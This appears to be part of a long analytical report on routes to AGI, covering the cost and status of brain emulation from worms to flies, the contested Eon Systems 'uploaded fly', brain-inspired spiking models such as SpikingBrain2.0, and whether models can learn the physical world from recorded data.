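| Arithmetic, updating synapses only when spikes arrive | $3.2\times10^{17}$ operations a second | About 4,800 |
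| Memory, without long-term learning | 1–3 petabytes | 12,500–37,500 |
| Memory, with long-term learning | 3–5 petabytes | 37,500–62,500 |

The figure of 1–3 petabytes comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, and it fits Schons's estimate of 20,000 chips for a human brain made of the simplest neurons. A brain that can learn needs extra numbers for each synapse, such as a record of recent activity. Estimates of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for such a brain are therefore mostly too low, unless engineers can leave out many weak synapses or compress the data. Newer chips hold 288 gigabytes each, so about 17,000 of them could store five petabytes.

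Running one human mind at roughly human speed on 37,500 to 62,500 H100s would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. Early emulations would therefore be a very expensive form of AGI. The number of synapses is also uncertain. The calculation assumes about 2,000 per neuron, while Schons implies 3,000 to 6,000, which would increase the memory needed by at least half.

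In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, mainly because of the time needed for communication between chips. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and used about 600 synapses per neuron. The experiment showed that a computer can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but the network wasn't a copy of anyone's brain.

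A lack of computing power isn't the main reason brain emulations don't exist. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has, but no one has yet completely emulated a worm.

### Worms, flies and mice

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recording of individual neurons | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | Complete, from about ten worms | About half the neurons | 136 detailed neurons in a simulated body |
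| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Imaged, with proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Particular circuits and reflexes |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About a cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 million neurons | Parts of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex | Tiny samples during medical treatment | Human-scale tests with inferred wiring |

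Researchers completed the worm's wiring map in 1986, after 15 years of work, by combining images from several worms. Critics of emulation often ask why nobody has turned the map into a working emulation of the worm. One reason is that the worm's neurons are hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons.

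BAAIWorm, a digital worm built by BAAI, is among the most advanced attempts. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles. The model senses its surroundings and moves towards an attractive chemical in a zigzag, much as real worms do. When its makers removed the synapses, the model's overall activity broke down and it moved forward less well.

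The team could check only five of the neuron models against direct electrical measurements, so it set the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. It also adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from worms, which makes the resemblance weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. BAAIWorm also has fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only one main behaviour, so it falls well short of a whole-brain emulation.

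Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, without modeling the biology. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The trend in their results suggests that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. This is the information-model approach applied to a brain. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it produces a simulation, because the network learns its own rules instead of copying the worm's.

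The fruit fly gives stronger evidence for emulation. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues then built an integrate-and-fire model from it. The map didn't show which connections excite other neurons and which inhibit them, so they used software that predicts this from how the synapses look.

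When researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signals reached the neurons that control feeding. The model also identified the pathway for cleaning the antennae. Its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, although nobody had trained it to feed or groom. This suggests that wiring alone contains a lot of information about what a brain does. But the model covered only simple responses, most of its neurons stayed silent during the feeding test, and it couldn't learn.

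In September 2026 researchers published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and it turns commands from the brain into leg and wing movements. Modellers can now trace a signal from the eyes to the neurons that drive the muscles. They can also compare flies to see which connections vary.

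The mouse brain is much harder than the fly brain because it has about 500 times as many neurons, and those neurons are larger and more complex. The biggest detailed map of a mouse brain covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of it. A US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

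### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. Points of light beside it represented activity in its brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, described several behaviours driven by the emulated brain's own circuits. It also said the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but that figure applied to the earlier model without a body.

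A few days later, Eon Systems explained in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that the team had combined existing parts: Shiu's brain model, another group's model of the fly's visual system, and a virtual body called NeuroMechFly. Shiu works on the project and owns shares in Eon. He also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, which discloses his shareholding.

The system works in a loop. When virtual dust lands on the fly or its leg touches sugar, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program then reads a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. One sets the forward speed, two control steering, and others trigger grooming or feeding. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the loop repeats.

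The brain model supplies commands like "go forward" or "turn left". Software in the virtual body, which its developers trained to imitate how real flies walk, turns these commands into joint movements. Eon Systems compare this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals, without modelling the engine. They also say they chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the visual activity was "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affected behaviour.

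The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in walking can make almost any signal look like behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, points out that the glowing activity in the video came from the visual model, while the separate Shiu model steered the body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* adds that the brain could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

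Another virtual fly supports this objection by showing that lifelike movement doesn't require a copied brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, called Eon's video misleading. He said that researchers most lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that a true fly upload is probably years to decades away. He has no doubt that it will eventually happen, but he worries that exaggerated claims will mislead investors and the public about how much neuroscientists understand.

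Eon concedes much of this in its reply. The company describes the fly as a research and demonstration platform, and says it doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. Andregg has argued that uploading comes in degrees. An adviser who helped found the company called the result a "partial upload", and said it was impressive that such a simple model of a connectome produced anything like animal behaviour.

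The adviser has a point, but Shiu's team had already shown this before Eon added a body. Calling the combined system an upload also wrongly suggests that the company copied a particular fly and what it had learned. A better test would be to scramble the model's wiring and see whether the virtual fly still behaves normally. If it does, the connectome isn't contributing much. The Carboncopies Foundation would also compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's, including activity in the neurons that track its heading.

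The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon intends to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon would need a wiring map that doesn't yet exist, or would have to guess most of the connections.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons $j$ connect to neuron $i$ in the integrate-and-fire equation, and through how many synapses. It doesn't directly give the strength $w_{ij}$, the leak time $\tau$ or the threshold at which the neuron fires. Suppose ten synapses join two neurons, and the second fires when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts. If each synapse adds 0.3 millivolts, a signal through all ten adds 3 millivolts and the second neuron doesn't fire. If each adds 0.8, the total is 8 and it does fire, though the wiring map can look the same in both cases.

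The size of a synapse partly indicates its strength, but the strength also depends on which receptor proteins it contains, and electron microscopes can't distinguish most of these. Recordings of neural activity are of limited help because many combinations of parameters can produce the same activity. Researchers get better information by activating one neuron at a time and watching how the others respond.

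Randi and colleagues measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm. The results often differed from what the wiring predicted. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, a family of such chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues say no worm simulation accounts for them.

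Chemical signals also change how a fixed circuit behaves. A hungry fly and a full one can respond differently to the same sugar, even if their wiring is identical. Shiu's model does not include hunger, so it responds to sugar the same way every time.

Plasticity is harder still, because the model needs rules for how $w_{ij}$ changes, as well as its current value. Some changes last less than a second. Others strengthen or weaken a synapse for hours, and over days a brain can grow new synapses and remove old ones. A map can't show any of this happening, because making the map destroys the brain. Researchers can study synapses in a dish or watch small areas of living tissue, but they can't follow every synapse in a brain while an animal learns.

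Without these rules, an emulation might follow a conversation briefly, since some memory depends on ongoing activity, but it wouldn't remember the conversation the next day. Notes would help it less than they help a language model, because it could read them only at human speed and would then forget them. Small errors in the rules could also accumulate, so a copy that behaved normally at first might gradually become confused or unstable.

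This weakens the claim that people can copy a brain without understanding it. They may not need a theory of thought, but they do need to know how synapses change, and neuroscientists don't yet understand this well enough to build a model that learns as an animal does.

A supporter can reply that researchers should have to learn the rules neurons follow only once. Wiring differs from person to person, but neurons of the same type probably follow similar rules in everyone, so results from one brain could help with all the others. AGI also doesn't require a copy of a particular person, since an emulation of a generic human brain would count if it could learn. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals.

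There are early signs that this strategy can work. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study of the elephantnose fish, which combined a wiring map of part of the hindbrain with other data to explain how a circuit learns to predict sensory signals. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date. The model covers one specialised circuit, so it doesn't show whether the same approach would work for human memory or reasoning.

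Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to start with worms, fish and flies, and to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals. Researchers could then find out which details a model needs, and apply what they learn to larger brains whose activity they can't fully record. Starting with the worm costs the least, but many of its neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes, so the rules that govern them may not apply to mammals. Zebrafish neurons do use spikes, and Google and its collaborators have released a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from a single zebrafish larva. Researchers can use it to test how well a vertebrate's wiring predicts its neural activity.

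## The case for borrowing the brain's principles without copying a brain

Developers of brain-inspired AI take the features that make brains efficient, such as how neurons connect and how synapses change, and build them into otherwise conventional machines. These machines have to work well, but they don't have to behave like any particular person or animal, so their designers can leave out any biological details that would hinder performance.

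People often treat borrowing the brain's principles as the same thing as emulating a brain. Both need maps and recordings of neurons, and writers don't always keep the names separate. Huang spoke of brain-inspired intelligence in his 2023 interview, while Hannas and colleagues call his third route brain emulation. Some projects also serve both purposes. *BrainCog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents a software platform for building brain-inspired AI and for simulating brains at several scales. Discoveries from a project to copy a brain could also speed up ordinary AI.

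Researchers who borrow only a few of the brain's principles don't have to map and measure a whole brain, but they do have to guess which principles matter. They also give up the main attraction of emulation, which is that a copy could work without anyone understanding it.

### Energy and data

Xu Bo and Pu Muming (Mu-ming Poo in his English publications) are among the best-known supporters of this approach. In *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence* (2023), they call language models a feasible way to develop AGI but object to how much energy they use (a human brain runs on about 20 watts).

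Flourish, an American start-up that hopes to narrow the energy gap between chips and brains, says a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). At that rate, each card would draw about 600 watts, and the 37,500 cards that a human brain emulation might need would draw over 22 megawatts, more than a million times as much as the original brain. Copying a brain onto today's chips would therefore lose its energy advantage.

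The energy a job takes depends on how long it runs as well as how much power it draws. A brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day, and a 600-watt card uses the same amount in 16 minutes. If a model can do the day's work in less card time than that, it uses less energy than the brain. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* puts the brain's advantage at a factor of thousands, but partly by comparing it with a whole training run, which a developer does once for many users. Low power matters most in a robot or a phone, which runs on a battery.

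Brains also keep learning, and they need little data. Xu and Poo estimate that a large language model trains on about a trillion tokens. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day would need more than 100,000 years to hear that much.

This doesn't prove that brains have a better way of learning, because a baby starts with structure that a language model has to get from data. Xu and Poo credit evolution with that structure, which includes the brain's cell types and overall wiring. Researchers should study wiring if most of the advantage comes from this inherited structure, or learning rules if it comes from how synapses change. Xu and Poo recommend studying both.

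### One spiking neuron

In an ordinary artificial network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a number. A spiking neural network instead uses neurons like the integrate-and-fire ones in brain emulations, which send a pulse only when their voltage reaches a threshold. A simple version updates the voltage $V$ once per step:

$$V_t = 0.8\,V_{t-1} + I_t$$

Here $I_t$ is the total weighted input at step $t$, and the 0.8 means a fifth of the charge leaks away at each step. Suppose the neuron fires when its voltage reaches 10 and then resets to zero.

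| Step | Charge left after the leak | New input | Voltage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 | Silent |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 | Silent |
| 3 | 3.8 | 4 | 7.8 | Silent |
| 4 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 | Spike, then reset to 0 |

If the same three inputs had arrived ten steps apart, the voltage would never have risen above 6 and the neuron would not have fired. So a spiking neuron responds to the timing of its inputs as well as their size.

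Borrowing the brain's principles can also save energy. Neuromorphic chips designed for spiking networks can stay idle until a spike arrives and then add a weight, which takes less energy than multiplying two numbers. An ordinary graphics card gains much less from spikes because it is built to do large blocks of multiplication at once.

### Learning from timing

Spikes also give synapses something to learn from. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving neuron, since it may have helped to cause the second spike. It gets weaker if the sending neuron fires just after. Poo and Guo-qiang Bi measured this effect in cultured rat neurons in the 1990s. A common formula for the change in strength is

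$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\, e^{\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta t$ is how long after the sender the receiver fires, $\tau$ sets how quickly the effect fades, and $A_+$ and $A_-$ set its size. If $A_+$ is 1% and $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 5 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by 0.78%, and a gap of 40 milliseconds by only 0.14%.

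Language models learn by backpropagation. After each batch of guesses, the training program works backwards through the layers, using calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This requires a record of every artificial neuron's output and a precise error signal for each neuron. Neuroscientists doubt that brains have anything quite like this.

The timing rule needs only information available at the synapse, so a machine could apply it constantly while it works. But the rule doesn't depend on whether the result was good. A robot that learned to pour this way would strengthen any connection whose neurons fired in sequence, including connections that caused a spill. Brains also release chemicals that influence learning at many synapses at once, and Xu and Poo want artificial learning rules to include something similar. Even then, many synapses would share one signal, whereas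 backpropagation calculates a separate correction for each weight. These separate corrections are probably a large part of why backpropagation works so well in big networks.

Xu and Poo suggest combining rules based on plasticity with backpropagation and running the resulting networks on neuromorphic chips. Their article is a short proposal and reports no new experiments.

BrainCog, which Zeng Yi leads at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, provides ready-made parts for building spiking networks. Researchers can use it to try to reproduce perception, decision-making, reasoning, movement and social cognition. This range of functions doesn't show how well spiking networks compete with standard ones.

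### A spiking language model

Xu's group has published a more direct comparison. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model from Alibaba, into a partly brain-inspired model with about 5 billion parameters.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | SpikingBrain2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight general tests | 69.6 | 66.3 |
| BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (one of the eight) | 62.1 | 65.9 |
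| RULER, on using long texts (one of the eight) | 62.3 | 50.9 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 76.7 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 | 43.3 |

The mathematics scores come from versions given extra training in reasoning. Pan and colleagues attribute most of that gap to a shortage of equally hard training problems. This is plausible, but they haven't yet shown that better data would close the gap.

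The converted model can start answering a 4-million-token prompt in about a tenth of the time the original takes. The speedup comes from less compute-intensive forms of attention, the transformer's method of relating tokens to one another, and doesn't depend on spikes.

The spikes come from writing each neuron's output as a binary number, with a spike for each 1. An output of 5 is 0000101 in seven binary digits, so the neuron spikes at two of seven steps, and a suitable chip can skip the other five. In Pan and colleagues' tests, about 64% of the steps had no spikes, and accuracy fell by 0.69%. In their simulation, a purpose-built chip used 46.5% to 48.1% less power than a design doing ordinary 8-bit arithmetic.

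Halving the power is useful, but it falls far short of closing the 30-fold gap that Flourish describes. The model also leaves out much of what makes a spiking neuron resemble a real one, including the leak, because networks of more realistic neurons are hard to train at this scale. And it learned by backpropagation, first as Qwen3 and again during the conversion. SpikingBrain2.0 is therefore good evidence that spikes can carry out a language model's calculations with less power, but it provides no evidence that brain-like learning could produce such a model.

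### Borrowing a fly's wiring

Other researchers borrow the wiring itself. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the connectome of a fruit fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, as the fixed middle of an artificial network. Training changed only the links into and out of it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the network labelled 58% correctly, compared with 52% for a similar network with random connections in the middle. This suggests that the fly's wiring helps even with a task that no larva faces. But networks in which all connections are trained score well above 90%.

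The team's chess results are more striking but harder to interpret. After training on 10,000 games, one version solved about 60% of chess puzzles, nearly ten times the rate of any transformer in the comparison. However, it received each position through another network whose design already included the possible moves and marked which were legal or captures. The transformers had to learn all this from the games. A later version solved 91.7% and beat a larger transformer, but it had help from a program that searched ahead through possible moves. Attaching the same extra parts to random wiring would show how much the fly's wiring contributed.

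A network with few parameters may still need many operations to run. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) reports that image networks based on the fly's visual system need more operations than ResNet18, a standard image network.

### Flourish

Two of the researchers behind the larva experiment, Jacob and Joshua Vogelstein, also co-founded Flourish, according to Hoodline (2026). Deutscher says Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon started the company in 2025. Reardon created the project that became Internet Explorer, later earned a doctorate in neuroscience, and co-founded CTRL-Labs, which developed a wristband for controlling devices with hand gestures. In June 2026 WIRED reported that Flourish had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos.

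Flourish plans to derive new algorithms from real neurons. It intends to equip its own laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, groups of neurons that many neuroscientists think play a key role in processing information. Hoodline reports that Reardon wants "a synthetic artificial intelligence brain that runs on 50 watts or less". Fifty watts is two and a half times what a human brain uses, and about a twelfth of the 600 watts implied by the company's figure for a graphics card. Flourish is reportedly talking to a chipmaker about a processor that could run its model, but it isn't designing its own chip.

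The company expects a breakthrough within five years and hopes to put a continually learning model on consumer devices before then. While the company was still raising the money, The Next Web noted that it had not demonstrated a working model, a benchmark result or a product. The larva experiment was separate academic research, so it doesn't count as a demonstration by the company. Investors are paying for Reardon's record and the chance of much cheaper AI.

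A phone can already run a small language model on less than fifty watts, so Flourish's power target is ambitious only if Flourish also specifies what its system must be able to do.

### Has neuroscience driven AI before?

Supporters can point to history. Xu and Poo say the brain's wiring has already inspired several standard parts of artificial networks, including convolution.

Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition for years, are the best example for supporters of this approach. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge only in one exact place, while others respond to it across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this pattern in a 1980 network, which alternated layers that detect a feature with layers that tolerate changes in its position. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar design to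 read handwritten digits using backpropagation, a method that didn't come from neuroscience.

Reinforcement learning draws more on psychology. Over a century ago Edward Thorndike watched cats escape from puzzle boxes and concluded that animals repeat actions that bring satisfaction. Sutton and Andrew Barto later developed algorithms from ideas about animal learning and the mathematics of control. One of these algorithms adjusts its predictions according to the difference between the reward it predicted and what followed. In the 1990s this algorithm helped neuroscientists explain the activity of dopamine neurons, which behave much like its error signal and fire more when a reward is better than expected.

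The transformer fits the claim badly. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translation, and a main attraction was its ability to process all the words of a training sentence at once, which suits graphics chips. The word "attention" comes from psychology, but in a transformer it means a weighted average. Xu and Poo credit the brain with inspiring only "revised" versions of the transformer. According to *Linguistics and human brain*, language models come largely from engineering practice, although their conceptual roots include a theory of how brains process information.

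Neural networks go back to a 1943 model in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated neurons as simple logical switches. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish" because nervous systems aren't wired that way. If Cobb is right, the most successful line of AI research began with a badly wrong picture of the brain. This history supports looking to the brain for ideas but gives little support to the view that AI needs accurate biology.

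### Reaching the same functions by other means

Critics reply that engineers can get the same abilities without studying the brain, much as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Brains save energy by keeping most neurons silent at any moment, and language models get a similar saving from "mixture of experts" designs, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. Even SpikingBrain2.0 uses a method from the language-model company Moonshot AI for one of its two main forms of attention. Pan and colleagues compare their memory design to the way the hippocampus and neocortex interact, but the design would save just as much computing without the comparison.

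*Brain-AI convergence* examines whether the similarities between brains and AI are superficial or extend to the computations inside. Similar computations would suggest that brains contain the mechanisms AI needs, but also that engineers can find those mechanisms without borrowing from the brain.

The critics' reply is weaker for continual learning, which brains do and today's language models largely don't. Xu and Poo point to biological rules that control how stable a change in a synapse is. In 2017 DeepMind borrowed a similar principle for a method called elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned task A, the program trains it on task B by minimising

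$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2$$

where $L_B$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_{A,i}$ is its value after task A, and $F_i$ estimates how much task A depends on it. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect the old skill. Important weights become hard to change, and unimportant ones stay free to learn.

With this method, a single network learned a series of Atari games while forgetting much less than usual, though it didn't match separate networks trained on one game each. DeepMind still used backpropagation and needed no spikes, connectome or special chip. This is a simple way to borrow from the brain, but it hasn't enabled language models to retain what they learn during use.

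## Can a model learn the physical world from recorded data?

Supporters of information models and supporters of embodied models disagree most about what recordings leave out. A video of someone filling a glass doesn't show what would have happened if they had tilted the jug faster. Supporters of embodied models think a system has to try that itself. Supporters of information models expect a large enough collection of videos to include someone tilting the jug faster.

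### The grounding objection

Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, compare language models to a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A brain floats in a vat while a computer feeds it a convincing illusion of ordinary life. Putnam argued that when this brain uses the word "vat" it doesn't mean real vats, because nothing connects its word to them. Ma and colleagues (one of whom is Zhu Songchun, who built TongTong) think a language model's words lack grounding in the same way. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

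1. An AGI must understand the physical world.
2. To understand the physical world, a system must connect its symbols to real things.
3. Recorded data alone can't supply that connection. The system also has to act on things and see what happens.
4. Information models learn from recorded data alone.
5. So an information model can't be an AGI.

Most supporters of information models reject premise 3. Huang also comes close to rejecting premise 2, since he thinks a model can learn what symbols mean from how they relate to one another. Premise 4 has become less true since 2023, because developers now let language models practise on code and other tasks. Someone could therefore accept premise 3 and still expect a language model to become an AGI after enough practice.

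Putnam's story supports premise 2 better than premise 3. The computer generated everything the brain in the vat experienced, whereas a photograph of a cup exists because light bounced off a cup. Text is connected to cups less directly, through writers who have seen them, but Putnam accepted indirect connections of this kind. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he thought his word "elm" still meant elms because other speakers could tell them apart.

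Ma and colleagues also had two GPT-4 sessions exchange messages, starting from the remark "It is hot today". The exchange soon became a series of repeated thank-yous. The team connects this to a 1990 warning by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that a system which explains symbols only through other symbols will keep circling among them. But two people given the same opening might also run out of things to say, and the team didn't compare the sessions with human conversations.

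Ma and colleagues have better arguments for premise 3, including one about the concept of a cup. Bowls and bins are also round containers, and some cups have no handle, so appearance isn't enough to identify a cup. A child learns what cups are for by drinking from them and feeling their weight and warmth. Ma and colleagues conclude that pictures and text without interaction are "far from enough" to learn a new concept.

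The other argument comes from experiments by the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel, who showed children a machine that lights up when someone puts a "blicket" on it. The children watched demonstrations and then played with the objects. According to Ma and colleagues, people who actively experiment get better at identifying blickets and predicting what happens when someone adds or removes an object. In a simulated version from 2022, systems based on language models did much worse than simple search methods. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which requires exploring unfamiliar environments, suggests that models have since become much better at this kind of learning.

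### What a recording can reveal

Suppose the blicket machine lights up whenever blocks A and B are on it together. Either block could be the blicket, or both could, and more recordings of the pair wouldn't settle it. Putting A on the machine alone would help, because if the machine stays dark, B must be the blicket. But a recording of someone else doing this would help just as much. The learner needs to see the right experiment, but it may not have to perform it itself. Acting does let the learner choose the experiment that answers its question.

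Recordings can also mislead. Suppose these are the true chances of a spill:

| | Narrow glass | Wide glass |
|---|---|---|
| Slow pour | 20% | 2% |
| Fast pour | 50% | 10% |

If people always pour slowly into narrow glasses and quickly into wide ones, recordings will show spills in 20% of slow pours and 10% of fast ones. Pouring slowly looks like a mistake. A robot that used both glasses equally often and always poured slowly would find that

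$$P(\text{spill} \mid do(\text{slow})) = 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.11$$

where "do" means that the robot sets the speed instead of just observing it. If it always poured fast, it would spill 30% of the time. More videos of careful people wouldn't correct the error, because two of the four boxes in the table would stay empty. A few videos of careless people would fill them.

Supporters of information models reply that records of the world contain a great deal of its structure. For example, text mentions many distances and travel times between cities. A flat map of 100 cities has 200 coordinates, or 197 unknowns if position and rotation don't matter, but there are 4,950 distances between pairs of cities, far more than needed to work out the map's shape. The distances don't show which way is north, and a mirror image would fit them equally well, but a few sentences about which cities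 lie north or west of others would settle both. So relations between symbols can contain a lot of information about space, although this doesn't show that a model trained to predict text recovers it.

### Looking inside models

Researchers can check with a probe, a simple formula that tries to read a fact from a model's internal numbers. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world. They recorded the internal numbers $h$ for each name and fitted

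$$\text{(latitude, longitude)} = Wh + b$$

on some of the places. For the largest model, the formula explained about 91% of the variation in the locations of the other places. It worked much less well for locations within New York City. The models had trained only on text, so this is good evidence that text can teach a model roughly where things are.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested for this in 2022 with a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the state of each square with an error rate of about 2%. The team then altered the model's internal numbers so that the probe would read a different board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. The model had therefore built something like a board and was using it to predict moves. However, Othello has only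 64 squares and fixed rules, so it is much easier to reconstruct than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

Other results are less favourable. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always gave valid directions, but the street maps implied by their answers contained impossible streets. When the team forced detours on 1% of turns, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 70%. A model trained on random routes coped much better, probably because it had seen turns that a sensible driver would avoid. The random routes were also recorded data, so the taxi model's weakness came from too little variety in its training data rather than from its inability to act in the world.

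In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when they trained it further to calculate the forces on the planets, its answers implied different laws for different sets of solar systems instead of Newton's law of gravity. The result is evidence against the claim that a good predictor must have found the rule behind its data. It doesn't directly support premise 3, because astronomers found the law by observing the planets, without intervening in their motion.

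A 2025 study by Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA, the predecessor of the video model that LeCun's team later used to control robot arms, had learned how physical objects behave. They showed it pairs of videos, one of which broke a basic rule of physics, for example by having an object vanish behind a screen, and measured how far each video departed from V-JEPA's predictions. On a test called IntPhys, the impossible video departed further in 98% of pairs. V-JEPA scored only 60% to 70% on two other tests, where guessing would score 50%. Models that predicted pixels, and the language models with vision that the team tried, did little better than chance.

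V-JEPA learned only by watching, so a system can learn some basic facts about objects without acting on them. Anyone who defends premise 3 has to say which further facts require action.

### Turning everything into tokens

BAAI's model Emu3 is a test of how far prediction alone can go. It uses next-token prediction both to understand pictures and to generate them, while many other systems use a separate method for each. The team published it in *Nature* in February 2026, although Huang said in an interview in Geopolitechs that the work dates from 2024.

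To turn a picture into tokens, an encoder shrinks it by a factor of eight in each direction and replaces each patch with the closest entry in a learned list of 32,768 patterns. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 tokens, while a page of text needs only several hundred. *Emu3.5* (2025) reports that the next version cut the number for a picture to 1,024. Its developers trained it on over 10 trillion tokens, mostly frames and transcripts from internet videos.

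*Unified Vision-Language-Action Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UniVLA, a system with 8.5 billion parameters that extends Emu3 to robots. It plans up to ten movements at a time, each represented by seven numbers for the hand's position, rotation and grip. A mathematical transform rewrites the sequence as a mixture of slow and fast waves. A smooth movement needs mostly slow waves, so most of the numbers for fast waves round to zero and the sequence compresses into a few tokens. The 1,024 possible action tokens replace the last 1,024 entries in the language vocabulary.

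UniVLA learns by next-token prediction from training data arranged like one long text: an instruction, a picture, some movements, the next picture, and more movements.

The CALVIN benchmark tests a simulated robot arm on 34 kinds of task, such as opening a drawer. The arm receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes before failing. Developers can train on all four of the benchmark's environments or leave out the one used for testing.

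| System | Test environment included in training | Test environment left out |
|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 4.63 | 4.41 |
| RoboVLMs | 4.49 | 4.25 |
| UP-VLA | 4.42 | 4.08 |
| GR-1 | 4.21 | 3.06 |

UniVLA beat all of these systems, which were designed for robots, though it beat some only narrowly. In the unfamiliar environment, it completed all five instructions 75% of the time. This supports Huang's claim that a general method can match specialised ones. It also counts against a strong version of premise 3, because UniVLA learned entirely from recordings, without practice. But the recordings came from people operating the same simulated arm, and the 34 tasks cover only a tiny part of the physical world.

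Wang and colleagues also tested what kind of recording helps most. Before training UniVLA on the final tasks, they gave copies of it different kinds of extra training on recordings from existing robotics datasets.

| Extra training | CALVIN score (out of 5) | Success on LIBERO | Success on SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 48.5% | 0% |
| Predicting movements | 0.52 | 43.9% | 0% |
| Predicting a picture from text | 3.79 | 69.8% | 6.3% |
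| Predicting video | 3.59 | 78.9% | 17.7% |
| Predicting video from an instruction | 4.61 | 94.2% | 64.6% |

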